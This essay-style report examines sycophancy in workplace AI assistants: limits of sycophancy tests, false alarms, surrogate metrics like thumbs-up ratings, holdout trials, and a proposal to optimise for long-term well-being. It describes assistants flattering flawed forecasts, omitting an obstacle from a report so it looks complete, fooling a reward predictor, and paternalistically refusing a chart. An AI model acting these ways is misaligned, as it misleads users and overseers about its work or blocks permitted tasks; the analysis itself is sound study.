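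The overall score is a weak measure of sycophancy, because a model could improve by ten points on other rules and still flatter users as much as before. With fewer than three prompts per part, the test also measures each behaviour only roughly. It doesn't measure user approval. GPT-5 scored higher than GPT-4o, but some users found it colder.

The prompts also don't cover agentic work, in which a model carries out tasks itself and may run into obstacles. OpenAI tests this separately. In the Model Spec, OpenAI asks its models to be open about their actions, especially anything a reasonable user might find surprising. But leaving out an obstacle could easily raise approval. If an assistant couldn't open last year's sales file and estimated the trend without it, its report would look more complete with no mention of the problem.

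### Prompts, sources and checks at work

The easiest change an employee can make is to ask for criticism without first stating the answer they expect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that models agreed inappropriately less than half as often with users who seemed open to disagreement.

An assistant that looks harder for faults will also report some that don't exist. Suppose 10 of 100 forecasts contain a serious error, and the assistant flags nine of these and also 18 of the 90 sound forecasts. If each check takes an hour, checking all 27 costs £1,350 at £50 an hour. If each of the nine errors would have cost £20,000, the checks prevent £180,000 in losses. But two in three warnings are false alarms, so the analyst might reasonably get irritated and start to ignore the assistant. The employer could reduce this risk by allowing time for the checks.

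Source links have a similar drawback. Suppose Chanda and colleagues' dermatologists had changed their answer to CORA's only if they thought at least one source supported it. In the cases where only the doctor or only CORA was right, this rule would have blocked 25 wrong answers from CORA but also 50 right ones. The doctors' accuracy would have been 84.1%, compared with the 82.6% they achieved using their own judgement and the 87.5% they would have reached by accepting every answer from CORA. The rule would be better than accepting every answer only if changing a right answer to a wrong one did more than twice as much harm as failing to correct an error.

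In *Designing Against Deskilling*, feedback reduced people's reliance without improving their judgement of their own work, so making people more cautious is different from making their trust warranted. Displaying the model's confidence might help people choose which answers to check, because in Steyvers and colleagues' study the models' confidence was a better guide to their accuracy than the impression readers got from their explanations. The display would have to be well calibrated on the employer's own work, though, since a false "95% sure" could lead employees to skip checks they would otherwise have made.

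### Measuring results that arrive later

Some results take months to appear, such as whether a forecast was right or a contract survived a dispute. A company can record what the assistant advised and compare it with what happened. To learn whether a new version caused an improvement, it also needs a comparison group, such as a long-running holdout in which randomly chosen customers keep the old version for perhaps six months while everyone else gets the new one. Assigning whole teams is better than assigning individuals, because colleagues share work. The company must also count people who stop using the assistant, or a version that drives away its unhappiest users will look better than it is.

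A trial needs many forecasts to detect a change in how often rare errors occur. If 2% of forecasts go badly wrong and a new version reduces this to 1.5%, a trial would need about 11,000 forecasts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, by a standard calculation. It would need more if forecasts from the same team tended to go wrong together. One wholesaler could never produce that many, but an assistant company could collect them if enough customers shared their results. Assistant companies also replace models every few months, so the old version may be obsolete before the trial ends.

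A holdout could also measure long-term satisfaction, which OpenAI promised after the GPT-4o episode to weigh heavily. But the company would have to measure the accuracy of the forecasts directly.

Because waiting is expensive, companies often use a surrogate, a short-term measure that stands in for a later result. They learn from past data how often the later result, Y, follows each value, s, of the short-term measure. They then predict the effect of a new version:

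predicted change in Y = Σₛ [P(s | new version) − P(s | old version)] × E(Y | s)

Here P(s | version) is how often a version produces s, and E(Y | s) is the average later result when s occurs. The prediction is reliable under these conditions:

- The new version affects the later result only by changing the short-term measure.
- The link between the two is the same in the new experiment as in the past data.
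- No hidden factor drives both. Experienced analysts, for example, might give more thumbs-ups and also make fewer errors.

Thumbs-up ratings can fail these conditions. Suppose that in past data, a costly error followed 10% of the forecast reviews that users rated thumbs-up and 20% of the rest. A new version raises the share of thumbs-ups from 60% to 80%, so the formula predicts that errors will fall from 14% to 12%. But the new version gets the extra thumbs-ups by praising flawed forecasts. Errors follow 18% of the reviews with a thumbs-up and still 20% of the rest, so the true error rate rises to 18.4%. The new version affected errors directly by leaving them uncorrected, and the ratings could not show this.

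Li and colleagues' surrogate, whether users return within six hours, predicted the results of Meta's A/B tests well, but those tests measured engagement. To measure accuracy, an employer could plant known mistakes in a random sample of old forecasts and count how many the assistant finds. The result is available the same day and predicts later losses well if the planted mistakes resemble real ones.

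### Should developers optimise for users' long-term interests?

In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that AI companies should offer at least one mode optimised for users' long-term well-being instead of their approval of the next reply. Users would choose this mode and pick a role for the assistant: a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. Days or weeks later, the company would ask them about things like regret or progress towards a goal. It could use the answers to test the assistant and, if they proved reliable, to train it.

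Training on delayed results is difficult because a single outcome may follow dozens of replies. One of the paper's suggestions is to train a model to predict the outcome partway through a conversation and use its predictions to reward individual replies. Suppose the predicted chance of a good outcome starts at 40%, rises to 70% after a flattering reply, and falls to 30% once the user acts on it. If each step's reward is the change in the prediction, the assistant gains 30 points and then loses 40, for a total of −10, so it gains nothing overall from the temporary rise. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that this method helps assign credit among replies but can't correct a badly chosen goal. The assistant might also learn to fool the predictor, which would be another form of reward hacking.

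The main objection is that developers would be deciding what is good for people. OpenAI gives a related reason for not letting its models pursue the good of humanity on their own initiative. If it trained them to decide which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, it would be settling moral questions for a very large number of people. Anderson and colleagues reply that users would choose the mode, see a brief reason whenever the assistant pushed back, and be able to overrule it, but concede that defaults and labels can still steer people. Anthropic tries to limit the problem by asking Claude to consider users' long-term flourishing without being paternalistic, and to respect decisions that are theirs to make.

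Users may also have good reasons to prefer speed to maximum accuracy. In January 2026, OpenAI reduced how long GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on a reply at its standard and light settings because users preferred faster answers. It did not publish the effect on accuracy. Users could still choose a longer setting, and some will wait for better work. When OpenAI released o3-pro in June 2025, expert reviewers preferred it to the faster o3 in every category they tested, and it did better on academic tests. A lawyer might sensibly choose the fast setting for an email and the slow one for a contract.

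At work, most gains in accuracy don't require the assistant to overrule anyone. If it tells the analyst about the double count and still makes the chart, the analyst learns of the problem and can decide what to present. Refusing to make the chart until the analyst changed the total would be paternalistic, and harmful if the assistant was wrong. The employer also has a legitimate say, because it pays for the error. It could require a second check of any forecast above a certain value, much as many firms require a second signature on large payments.

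Anderson and colleagues limit their proposal mainly to emotional support and life advice. They consider immediate preference a reasonable objective for coding, summarising and many other productivity tasks. This works when users can quickly see whether the result is right, but the wholesaler's forecast is a productivity task whose errors take a month to appear. A coach mode could be useful there too. If it were optional, the analysts most open to criticism would probably turn it on first, so their better forecasts would not prove that the mode worked. An employer could test this by switching it on for randomly chosen teams, then comparing their forecasts and continued use of the assistant with those of the other teams.
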